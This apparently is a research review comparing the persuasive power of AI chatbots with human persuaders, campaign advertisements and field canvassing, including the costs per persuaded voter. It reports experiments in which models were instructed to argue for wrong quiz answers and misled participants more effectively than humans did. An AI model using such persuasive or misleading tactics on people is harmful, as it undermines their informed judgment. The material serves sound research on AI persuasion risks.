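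When GPT-4 had these data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without the data. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%, the study's best-known figure. It means GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, not that 64.4% of participants changed their minds. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher.

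The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error, which had given a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't show that personalisation gave GPT-4 its advantage. The far larger British experiments found that personalisation added less than half a point.

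The human debaters had no financial incentive to persuade anyone and were defending sides they hadn't chosen. They seem to have persuaded very few people. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued themselves. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more. Its success shows that an AI can be more persuasive than a human without writing more, at least when the human has little incentive to persuade.

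Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, a human or Claude chatted with them and argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

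Quiz takers followed Claude's advice on 67.5% of questions and human persuaders' advice on 59.9%. Someone who ignored the chat would have matched the advice about 50% of the time, because the answer each persuader supported was chosen at random. Claude's result was about 18 points above that baseline, and the humans' was about 10. Claude was also better at misleading people. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of answers right, compared with 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55% when Claude did.

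The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and offering them a bonus did not make them skilled at persuasion. They also wrote far less than Claude, about 14 words per question compared with 70. In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the humans overall, though it was better at steering people to wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human results from the first experiment. Quiz answers are easier to change than political opinions because people who don't know an answer have good reason to take advice.

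Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per quiz question, mostly because people became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. After a question where they had confidently resisted such an argument, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No similar drop occurred with human persuaders. An AI that repeatedly deceives the same person may therefore lose its advantage, provided the person can recognise some of the errors.

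Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move 838 Americans who were for or against reducing immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Some talked with GPT-4o, some talked with a person who would earn $1 for changing the participant's opinion, and some only read the list of arguments that the AI and the human persuaders had received. Walter found no significant difference between the three groups.

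The experiment had no untreated control group, and Walter excluded people who started with a middle position. Some of the remaining participants would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway, so the change in each group overstates the persuasion. The comparison between groups is still fair because Walter assigned people to them at random, but with about 280 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for any of the three. The result is still what one would expect if AI's usual advantage comes from supplying more information, since the AI here had no more information than its rivals.

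### Campaign advertisements

Most voters see advertisements but never debate a trained persuader. The tuition-fee experiment by Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video, chosen because it had worked well in an earlier study, in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The video raised support by 0.349 points on the five-point scale and the chatbot by 0.363, a difference that could easily be chance. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.196 and 0.206, a little over half their initial size.

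A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the chatbot, now running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. The chatbot was again no more persuasive. The advertisements and the chatbot won over almost the same share of people, and on the full scale the advertisements did slightly better, by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100.

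Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In August, the chatbots raised support for lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The table shows how much each model increased the share of people holding the position it argued for.

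| Persuader | Immigration (pp) | Minimum wage (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 (from the 2025 study) |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

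The Claude models came first on both issues in both months, and Grok 4 came last in all but one comparison. Most gaps between models ranked next to each other are small enough to be due to chance, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle. The two months aren't directly comparable, because in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view.

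The advertisement's figure for the minimum wage is the least reliable in the table. A technical fault made the video appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9, a surprisingly large change given that the groups differed only slightly on the characteristics measured. The chatbots averaged 13.6 points, which is about 4 points above the unadjusted figure and nearly 8 above the adjusted one. The November experiment included no advertisement. The finding that AI now outperforms campaign advertising is therefore based mainly on a single video about immigration.

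### The average across studies

In research published up to the middle of 2025, AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and expressed each result in standard deviations to pool studies that used different scales. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is an advantage of 0.6 points, with an interval from about 1.5 points in favour of humans to 2.7 points in favour of AI.

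This average includes the studies by Goldstein, Salvi, Liu, Chen and their colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. About three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average near zero can therefore hide settings where AI is more persuasive than humans and others where it is less persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic or the use of conversation explained the variation, but twelve results are too few to separate these influences. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

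### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison so far between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Participants in Britain discussed a political issue by text with an AI or a person, without being told which. The researchers recruited increasingly skilled human persuaders and offered most of them substantial rewards.

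| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Opinion change (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation for results | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
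| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation for results; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, with about £10 per conversation for results and eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's measured advantage depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Its lead over ordinary workers was nearly twice its lead over the debaters, so studies that recruit only ordinary workers exaggerate how far AI surpasses capable people. The table can't separate the effects of skill and motivation, because the more skilled groups also had better incentives.

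The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive. Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

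Among people who began on the other side of an issue, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This advantage doesn't necessarily come with more false claims, since some models made a larger share of accurate claims than the humans did, though others were far less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of persuader, such as experienced politicians or salespeople, might do better. All their persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, while much everyday persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. The results also don't show how well humans would persuade in speech. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but typed chat may have been unfamiliar to them.

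### Better models or more words

The AI's apparent progress against advertisements between the two papers by Chen and colleagues has several possible causes. The later experiments used newer models, which also wrote much more. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot in August 2025 and 757 in November, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier experiments. The instructions also changed. The earlier chatbots followed training materials for human canvassers, which told them to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport. This was probably a poor choice, since deep canvassing did worse in the Science experiments than simply telling the AI to persuade.

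A weaker advertisement doesn't seem to explain the change. The immigration videos in the two papers each raised support for lower tuition fees by roughly 13 percentage points, although one was much longer, while the chatbots' effect on that question rose from about 13 points to 20. Because model, length and instructions all changed together, these experiments can't show which of them mattered.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested length more directly by making the AI write short replies at human speed. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this restricted AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI's whole lead over the best humans therefore seems to have come from how much and how fast it could write. Consistent with this, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness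 across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues fits less well. They used the same information prompt that had worked best in the Science experiments, but it gave no overall advantage. Evidently, a prompt that makes one company's model more persuasive can make another's less so. In November, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, though these gains could be due to chance. It lowered GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, and in August it had lowered GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7.

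Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 transcripts for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others. Conversations in which the chatbot urged the person to act, for example by calling a state representative, changed opinions more. GPT-5 did this unusually often when it wasn't instructed to concentrate on information. The ratings don't prove that calls to action persuade, because a chatbot may suggest a next step to people who are already changing their minds and argue back at those who aren't. The ratings measured how prominent evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made, so they don't directly contradict the findings about information density.

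The result from the restricted AI is the stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to it at random and didn't change the underlying models. If they are right that volume explains AI's lead, a more capable model won't necessarily be more persuasive per word, and the lead should shrink wherever people won't read 300-word replies. But an AI can write long, fact-filled replies in a second, which no human typist can match, so the reason for its lead hardly matters to a campaign deciding what to use.

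Human campaigners may be faster in practice than they were in the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't begin typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would face neither restriction. Walter's participants changed their views about as much after reading a list of arguments as after talking with an AI, which suggests that prepared text can be persuasive.

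### Donations and lasting effects

AI outperformed human persuaders at raising money too. In the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation from the £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, although more people also gave something.

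The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap between them was 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

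The timing of a conversation may therefore matter more than who conducts it. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the effect remained after five weeks. A campaign that used a chatbot in the last month before a vote could therefore keep much of its advantage over human persuaders, but most of that advantage would be gone by polling day if the campaign used the chatbot the previous winter.

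## What field experiments show about persuasion outside surveys

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to listen, which political campaigns can't do. To measure persuasion without payment, political scientists run field experiments, in which real campaigns contact voters during elections. Nearly all of these experiments have tested canvassers, phone calls, post, text messages and advertisements, not AI. In American general elections, such contact has hardly changed whom people vote for, which is the main reason to expect AI's effects to shrink outside surveys too. But campaigns have changed votes in some other contests, and the conditions under which they did so help to predict what a chatbot could do.

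### How a field experiment works

Suppose a campaign has a list of 10,000 voters. Researchers choose 5,000 at random, and the campaign sends canvassers only to their homes. A few weeks later, a polling firm with no visible link to the campaign asks all 10,000 how they will vote. As in a survey experiment, the difference between the two groups is the treatment effect. But in a field experiment, voters can ignore the message, the other side is campaigning too, and the effect has time to fade before anyone measures it.

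Many people are not home when canvassers visit. If canvassers talk to only 1,000 of the 5,000 voters assigned to hear a message and win over 50, support rises by one percentage point across the whole group but by five points among those who heard the message. Researchers can calculate the second figure by dividing the first by the share of voters reached, here a fifth. This also multiplies the random error by five, which is why many experiments have produced very uncertain estimates. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by sending canvassers to both groups, with an unrelated message for the control group, and comparing only the people who answered the door.

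American voter records show whether each person voted but not for whom. Researchers can therefore measure turnout for millions of people without surveying them. To measure vote choice, they have to run a survey or compare the vote totals of precincts, the small areas that report results separately.

### Campaign contact in general elections

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. This means a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

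Few earlier experiments had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation, in 2015 and 2016. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.50 to 1.66). The canvassers had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so lack of skill alone doesn't explain the small general-election effect.

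Most of these experiments tested a single extra contact, whose effect may be too small to detect. One pollster compared this to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health. Two experiments in the 2020 presidential election addressed this objection by testing much larger amounts of digital advertising.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation. Over eight months in five closely contested states, Acronym showed advertisements to each voter in the treatment group an average of 754 times. Overall turnout did not change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among voters who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these two effects was only narrowly statistically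 significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on vote choice, so they could not tell whether the campaign changed the minds of people who would have voted anyway.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with Meta, which owns both platforms. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other advertisements. Among 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, this had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Trump, political knowledge, polarisation or donations.

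Campaigns had mostly not been trying to persuade these people. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw their own party's advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters. Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% were for fundraising and 26% were for persuasion.

The result for vote choice is also less conclusive than "no detectable effect" suggests. If each party's advertisements win votes from its own supporters, the gains cancel out in an average across both parties. Allcott and colleagues also calculated the effect on each party's own supporters. They estimated that six weeks of Facebook advertisements widened a party's lead among its own supporters by 2.0 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 4.2). The upper end is equivalent to about one user in 50 switching sides. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect as large as that of a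 single chatbot conversation on American voters in 2024.

Campaigns have had more success getting supporters to vote. Working America's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers would gain more votes by mobilising supporters than by trying to persuade people. Text messages had a smaller effect, raising turnout by 0.25 percentage points in an experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterm elections, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Messages that only told people to vote early changed when people voted but not how many voted.

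### When campaigns do persuade

Ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law, are the clearest exception. Kalla and Broockman found that contact moved these votes by an average of 3.2 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0). In one of the experiments they include, Rogers and Middleton randomly assigned whole precincts to receive mailings about 12 measures. The mailings moved the vote on ten of the 12 by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Static messages on paper therefore changed people's actual votes, not just what they told a researcher.

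In primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, the average effect was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman call this clear evidence of persuasion, but the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Voters are also easier to persuade about candidates they know little about. In Ohio in late summer 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to the same voters about both the Senate and presidential races. They raised support for their Senate candidate by about 6 points and for their presidential candidate by about half a point. Survey experiments show a similar pattern. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed campaigns' tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote intention by 2.3 points in congressional and state races in 2018, 1.2 points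 in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, likewise found larger effects on opinions of the less familiar presidential candidate, and from messages that contained more information.

Contacting voters long before a general election sometimes persuades them, but the effect fades. The table shows the four cases in which Kalla and Broockman could follow an early effect over time. Each figure is the change in support in percentage points, and only those in the first column of figures are distinguishable from zero.

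| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailings, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature in Washington | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Early contact doesn't reliably persuade voters either. In all the earlier experiments that measured its immediate effect, the average effect was 2.1 points, and the confidence interval narrowly included zero. Working America's first canvass in Ohio, in May and June 2016, had no noticeable effect on the Senate race.

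A few campaigns have persuaded voters close to a general election by finding people who disagreed with their usual candidate on an important issue. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. It then sent them letters correcting the common belief that the Republican senator also shared that view, and the letters moved their votes by 3.9 points. In 2016, Working America used its early experiments to choose whom to visit later. In a policy brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition. The evidence for that figure is weaker because it comes partly from comparisons without random assignment.

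In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that canvassers had also durably reduced prejudice against transgender people by discussing it with residents on their doorsteps. This result doesn't contradict the near-zero effects on votes for candidates, because the study measured attitudes towards a group of people. But it shows that a conversation with a stranger can change a view for longer than the campaign contacts in the table did.

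### Why effects shrink outside surveys

Part of the gap between the chatbot experiments and the field experiments comes from what people were being persuaded about, rather than from the setting. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people saw either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. More than 90% of those assigned to a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, yet the advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by only 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Forced exposure therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect, and the effects of presidential campaigns were already small in surveys, before any loss from moving to the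 field.

Still, there are several reasons why an effect might be smaller outside a survey, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

People may not pay attention to advertisements. Facebook counts an impression whenever an ad appears in someone's feed, even if the person doesn't look at it, so hundreds of impressions may include only a few in which someone read the ad. Aggarwal and colleagues name inattention as a reason survey experiments may overstate effects, but they don't test it. The canvassing experiments suggest that inattention isn't the main obstacle to persuasion in general elections, because most voters who spoke face to face with a canvasser still didn't change their vote.

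Many people never receive a campaign's message. On Facebook, the average user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, but half saw about nine or fewer, and a fifth saw less than one. On Instagram, 43% saw less than one. Acronym could match only 60% of its target voters to an advertising audience, according to the published errata to the study by Aggarwal and colleagues. A message that reaches half its targets has half the effect on the group that it would have if it reached all of them. Incomplete reach can't explain Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average, because wherever possible that average includes only people the campaign reached.

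The paid volunteers in survey experiments may be unusual. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, 42% of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. But the advertisements had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and on people inside and outside the closely contested states, so a different mix of participants would probably have given a similar average. Kalla and Broockman also paid volunteers to answer surveys in their field experiments, and still found effects near zero. This evidence comes from studies of advertisements and canvassing, so it may not apply to people who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot.

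Participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Field experiments limit this bias by separating the message from the measurement. Kalla and Broockman's surveys asked dozens of questions on social and political topics and didn't mention the canvassers, and participants in the Facebook experiment didn't know that it concerned advertisements. There is little sign that this bias accounts for much of the measured persuasion. If it strongly inflated the results of survey experiments, those experiments should have found that presidential advertisements moved more than 0.7% of votes. Canvassing in Ohio also had an effect of nearly 6 points even though the survey was kept separate from the canvassing. In experiments that used precinct vote totals instead of surveys, contact in general elections had an average effect of −0.02 points, so the near-zero results don't depend on what voters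 told researchers.

Outside surveys, voters also hear from the other side. The near-zero effects can't be the result of the two sides' advertising cancelling out, because the opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group and so can't respond to them alone. Opposing messages could still make each contact less effective, because by election day voters have heard most of the arguments from someone. The fading effects in the table fit this explanation, but they also fit ordinary forgetting. Contact did have effects in the primaries and ballot measures, nearly all of which were competitive, so competition alone can't explain the near-zero effects.

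The best-supported explanation is that most voters in a general election have already made up their minds. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters learn most of what they want to know from the party label, and that few now hold opinions that would lead them to abandon their party. By election day, voters have also had weeks of news coverage and have probably retained whatever they care to know about the candidates. This explains why effects are larger in ballot measures, in less prominent races and among voters with a mistaken belief about a senator. Ballot measures differ from presidential elections in many ways besides the missing party label, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. The Ohio result is stronger evidence because the canvassers, the voters and the conversation were the same for both races.

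None of these experiments tested the same message both in a survey and in the field, so they can't show how much each cause contributes to the shrinkage. They also don't provide a single deflator, the fraction by which to multiply a survey effect to predict the effect in ordinary life. Estimates of that fraction have relied on expert judgement.

### What the results imply for chatbots

Kalla and Broockman's average describes the tactics that campaigns were using, and they think better ones may be possible. Researchers studying voter turnout have already used psychological theories to get sizeable effects from kinds of contact that had seemed weak. The near-zero average is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for chatbots, but their effects could be larger, and only field trials with AI persuaders can test this directly.

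A chatbot could reduce inattention once a conversation has started, because the person has to read and reply. It could also answer the other side's arguments when the voter raises them, which a leaflet can't do, and offer more new information than a canvasser can on a doorstep. The new information may matter most, because in research that Kalla and Broockman cite, it changed people's attitudes, while emphasizing what they already knew did little.

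Chatbots could also make it cheaper to find voters who disagree with their own party. The group in Oregon needed a survey to find them, and most voters don't answer surveys. A chatbot can ask about a voter's views in its first message and choose its arguments to fit the answer. But people who ignore a campaign's survey may well ignore its chatbot too. Working America's canvassers also began by asking voters about their main concern, and they had little success in the general election.

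The chatbot experiments during the 2024 presidential election suggest that people's existing views also limit AI persuasion. The chatbots moved vote intention by 1.4 to 2.1 points, about twice as much as presidential advertisements did in survey experiments, but much less than chatbots moved British opinion on policy issues. If chatbots kept this advantage outside surveys, doubling the field estimate of 0.13 points would give an effect of about a quarter of a point on the people who talked with them, and doubling the upper end of its confidence interval would give 1.1 points. This calculation is crude because the figures come from different elections and measures.

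A chatbot that converses better still can't reach people who never open the chat, remove the party label from the ballot, or prevent a voter from hearing the other side afterwards. There is also no good reason to think that AI's effects don't fade, since most of its effect on British opinions had gone within ten months. Unrepresentative volunteers and polite answers distort the measurement of persuasion, and a more capable chatbot would not fix that.

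Most of the AI experiments tested opinions on policy, so ballot measures are a better comparison for them than presidential elections. Human campaigns moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points, often by mail alone. A chatbot campaign about an obscure referendum question or a little-known primary candidate is therefore more likely to change votes than one about a presidential election, provided that people use the chatbot.

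The field evidence is also mostly American, and Kalla and Broockman's explanation depends on voters' loyalty to two familiar parties. Allcott and colleagues caution that political advertising may have larger effects in other countries. In the survey experiments on elections, chatbots shifted Canadian and Polish voters several times as much as American voters, so the average effect of zero in the United States may underestimate effects elsewhere.

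## How attention, exposure and cost limit AI persuasion

Before a chatbot can change a voter's mind, a campaign has to reach the voter, the voter has to agree to talk, and the conversation has to last long enough for the chatbot to present its arguments. The campaign loses people at each step, and it spends money contacting people who ignore it as well as those who respond.

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of how many people a campaign wins over:

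*people targeted × share who engage × effect on those who engage × persistence*

Suppose a campaign targets a million people and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. If the conversation raises support among these 10,000 people by 10 percentage points, the campaign gains 1,000 supporters, and if 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, it keeps 400. Doubling either the chatbot's effect or the share of people who talk to it would double that number. Survey experiments measure the effect precisely, and some also measure how long it lasts. They can't measure what share of people would talk to the chatbot in ordinary life, because all their participants have already agreed to take part.

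The four numbers also depend on one another. Simon expects people to avoid or discount what a chatbot tells them when they disagree with it, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. If so, a party's chatbot would talk mostly to its own supporters. In the Science experiments, participants who initially disagreed with the AI were persuaded more than average. A campaign that reaches mainly supporters should therefore expect less opinion change than a survey experiment suggests, though it might persuade more of them to vote.

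### Inviting people to talk to a chatbot

In two small trials in early 2025, Chen and colleagues measured what share of people would talk to a chatbot when invited by an advertisement on Meta's platforms. The advertisements offered no payment at first and a $1 gift card later.

| | Unpaid (February) | Paid $1 (March) |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| People who clicked (February) or took the survey (March) | 650 | 248 |
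| People who wrote at least one message | 55 | 102 |
| Spending on advertisements and gift cards | $199.74 | $264.35 |

Without payment, about one viewer in 260 wrote anything to the chatbot. Fewer than 5% of viewers clicked on the advertisement, and one in 12 of those who clicked wrote a message. In the trial that offered a dollar, about one viewer in 80 wrote something, roughly three times the share in the unpaid trial. The two trials used different advertisements in different months, so payment may not explain the whole increase.

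Payment also attracted people who had no interest in talking. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's opening line, which introduced the topic without arguing a position. But 73 of the 102 people who wrote a first message also wrote a second. Getting people to start a conversation seems harder than getting them to continue it, at least for one more message.

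Chen and colleagues then estimated the paid advertisement's potential effect nationwide. If 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, saw it and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations in which the user sent at least two messages. In their first survey experiment, the chatbot raised support for lower tuition fees by about 13 points immediately, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. Multiplying the 1.1 million conversations by this lasting effect gives about 57,000 new supporters, or one for every 2,300 people targeted.

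The persistence in this estimate, a little under 40%, is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The response rate is less certain because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people answer universities more readily than other senders, so a political campaign would probably get fewer conversations.

At the trial's prices, the national version would cost about $4.2 million, less than half of what Acronym spent on its 2020 campaign against Trump. A large campaign could afford that, so the number of people willing to talk limits it more than the budget does.

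### The cost of a persuaded voter

The cost per persuaded voter is the spending per contact divided by the expected net change in support per contact. Chen and colleagues assumed that every chatbot conversation had the full lasting effect of 5 points, so a campaign would need 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

In the unpaid trial, each conversation cost about $3.68: $3.63 for advertising and about 5 cents for running the AI. At twenty conversations per persuaded voter, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. With the gift cards, a conversation cost $2.64, or $53 per persuaded voter. On Prolific, the site that supplied the participants for the survey experiments, a conversation cost about $2.39 including the participant's payment and the site's fees, or $48 per persuaded voter. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them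 would gain about 5,500 supporters.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners told them that such advertisements cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. In the survey experiment, the video of a human advocate also had a lasting effect of about 5 points, but the researchers had told participants to watch it carefully. People waiting for a different video to start will pay less attention, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would have 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. A campaign would then need 2,000 views, costing $100, to gain one supporter.

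These figures have become the standard comparison. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports them from the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, where the upper figure for chatbots is $75. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites them to show that persuasion has become, "at least in theory, dirt cheap".

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status, not someone who changes their vote. Winning a vote for president would cost more. Lin and colleagues' chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points among people who heard the case for her. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, that is $114 to $175 per vote, even if none of the effect fades.

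### How the ranking depends on the deflator

Chen and colleagues obtained their 1% deflator for the video by surveying 12 of the 17 academics and campaign practitioners they had invited. They told them that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points immediately after viewing, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

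Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns have had very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbots' survey effect. The table shows the results if the same fraction of the survey effect remains for both.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
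| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% (highest) | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% (no reduction) | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The usual comparison takes the video's $100 from the top row and the chatbots' $48 to $74 from the bottom row. Within any one row, where the same deflator applies to both, the chatbot is 48 to 74 times as expensive as the video. This is because a conversation costs that many times as much as a view of the advertisement, and both had about the same effect in the survey.

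Even if chatbots keep their full effect, the video is cheaper than all three ways of recruiting people for a chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its own effect. The median expert expected it to keep seven times that much. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. Google's own data suggest that unskippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even if it kept only 1% of its effect.

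Applying the same 14% deflator to chatbots as to video probably discounts chatbots too heavily, however, because it counts some inattention twice. Part of the video's loss comes from viewers who look away, while the price of a chatbot conversation already includes the cost of advertisements shown to people who never wrote anything.

Assuming that conversations on Meta keep 100% of the effect found in the survey experiments is too generous, though. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. They also counted a conversation once the user had written one message, whereas participants in the survey experiments typically wrote four, totalling about 90 words or more. Requiring two messages raises the cost per persuaded voter in the paid trial from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues did not measure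 whether the conversations on Meta changed anyone's opinion.

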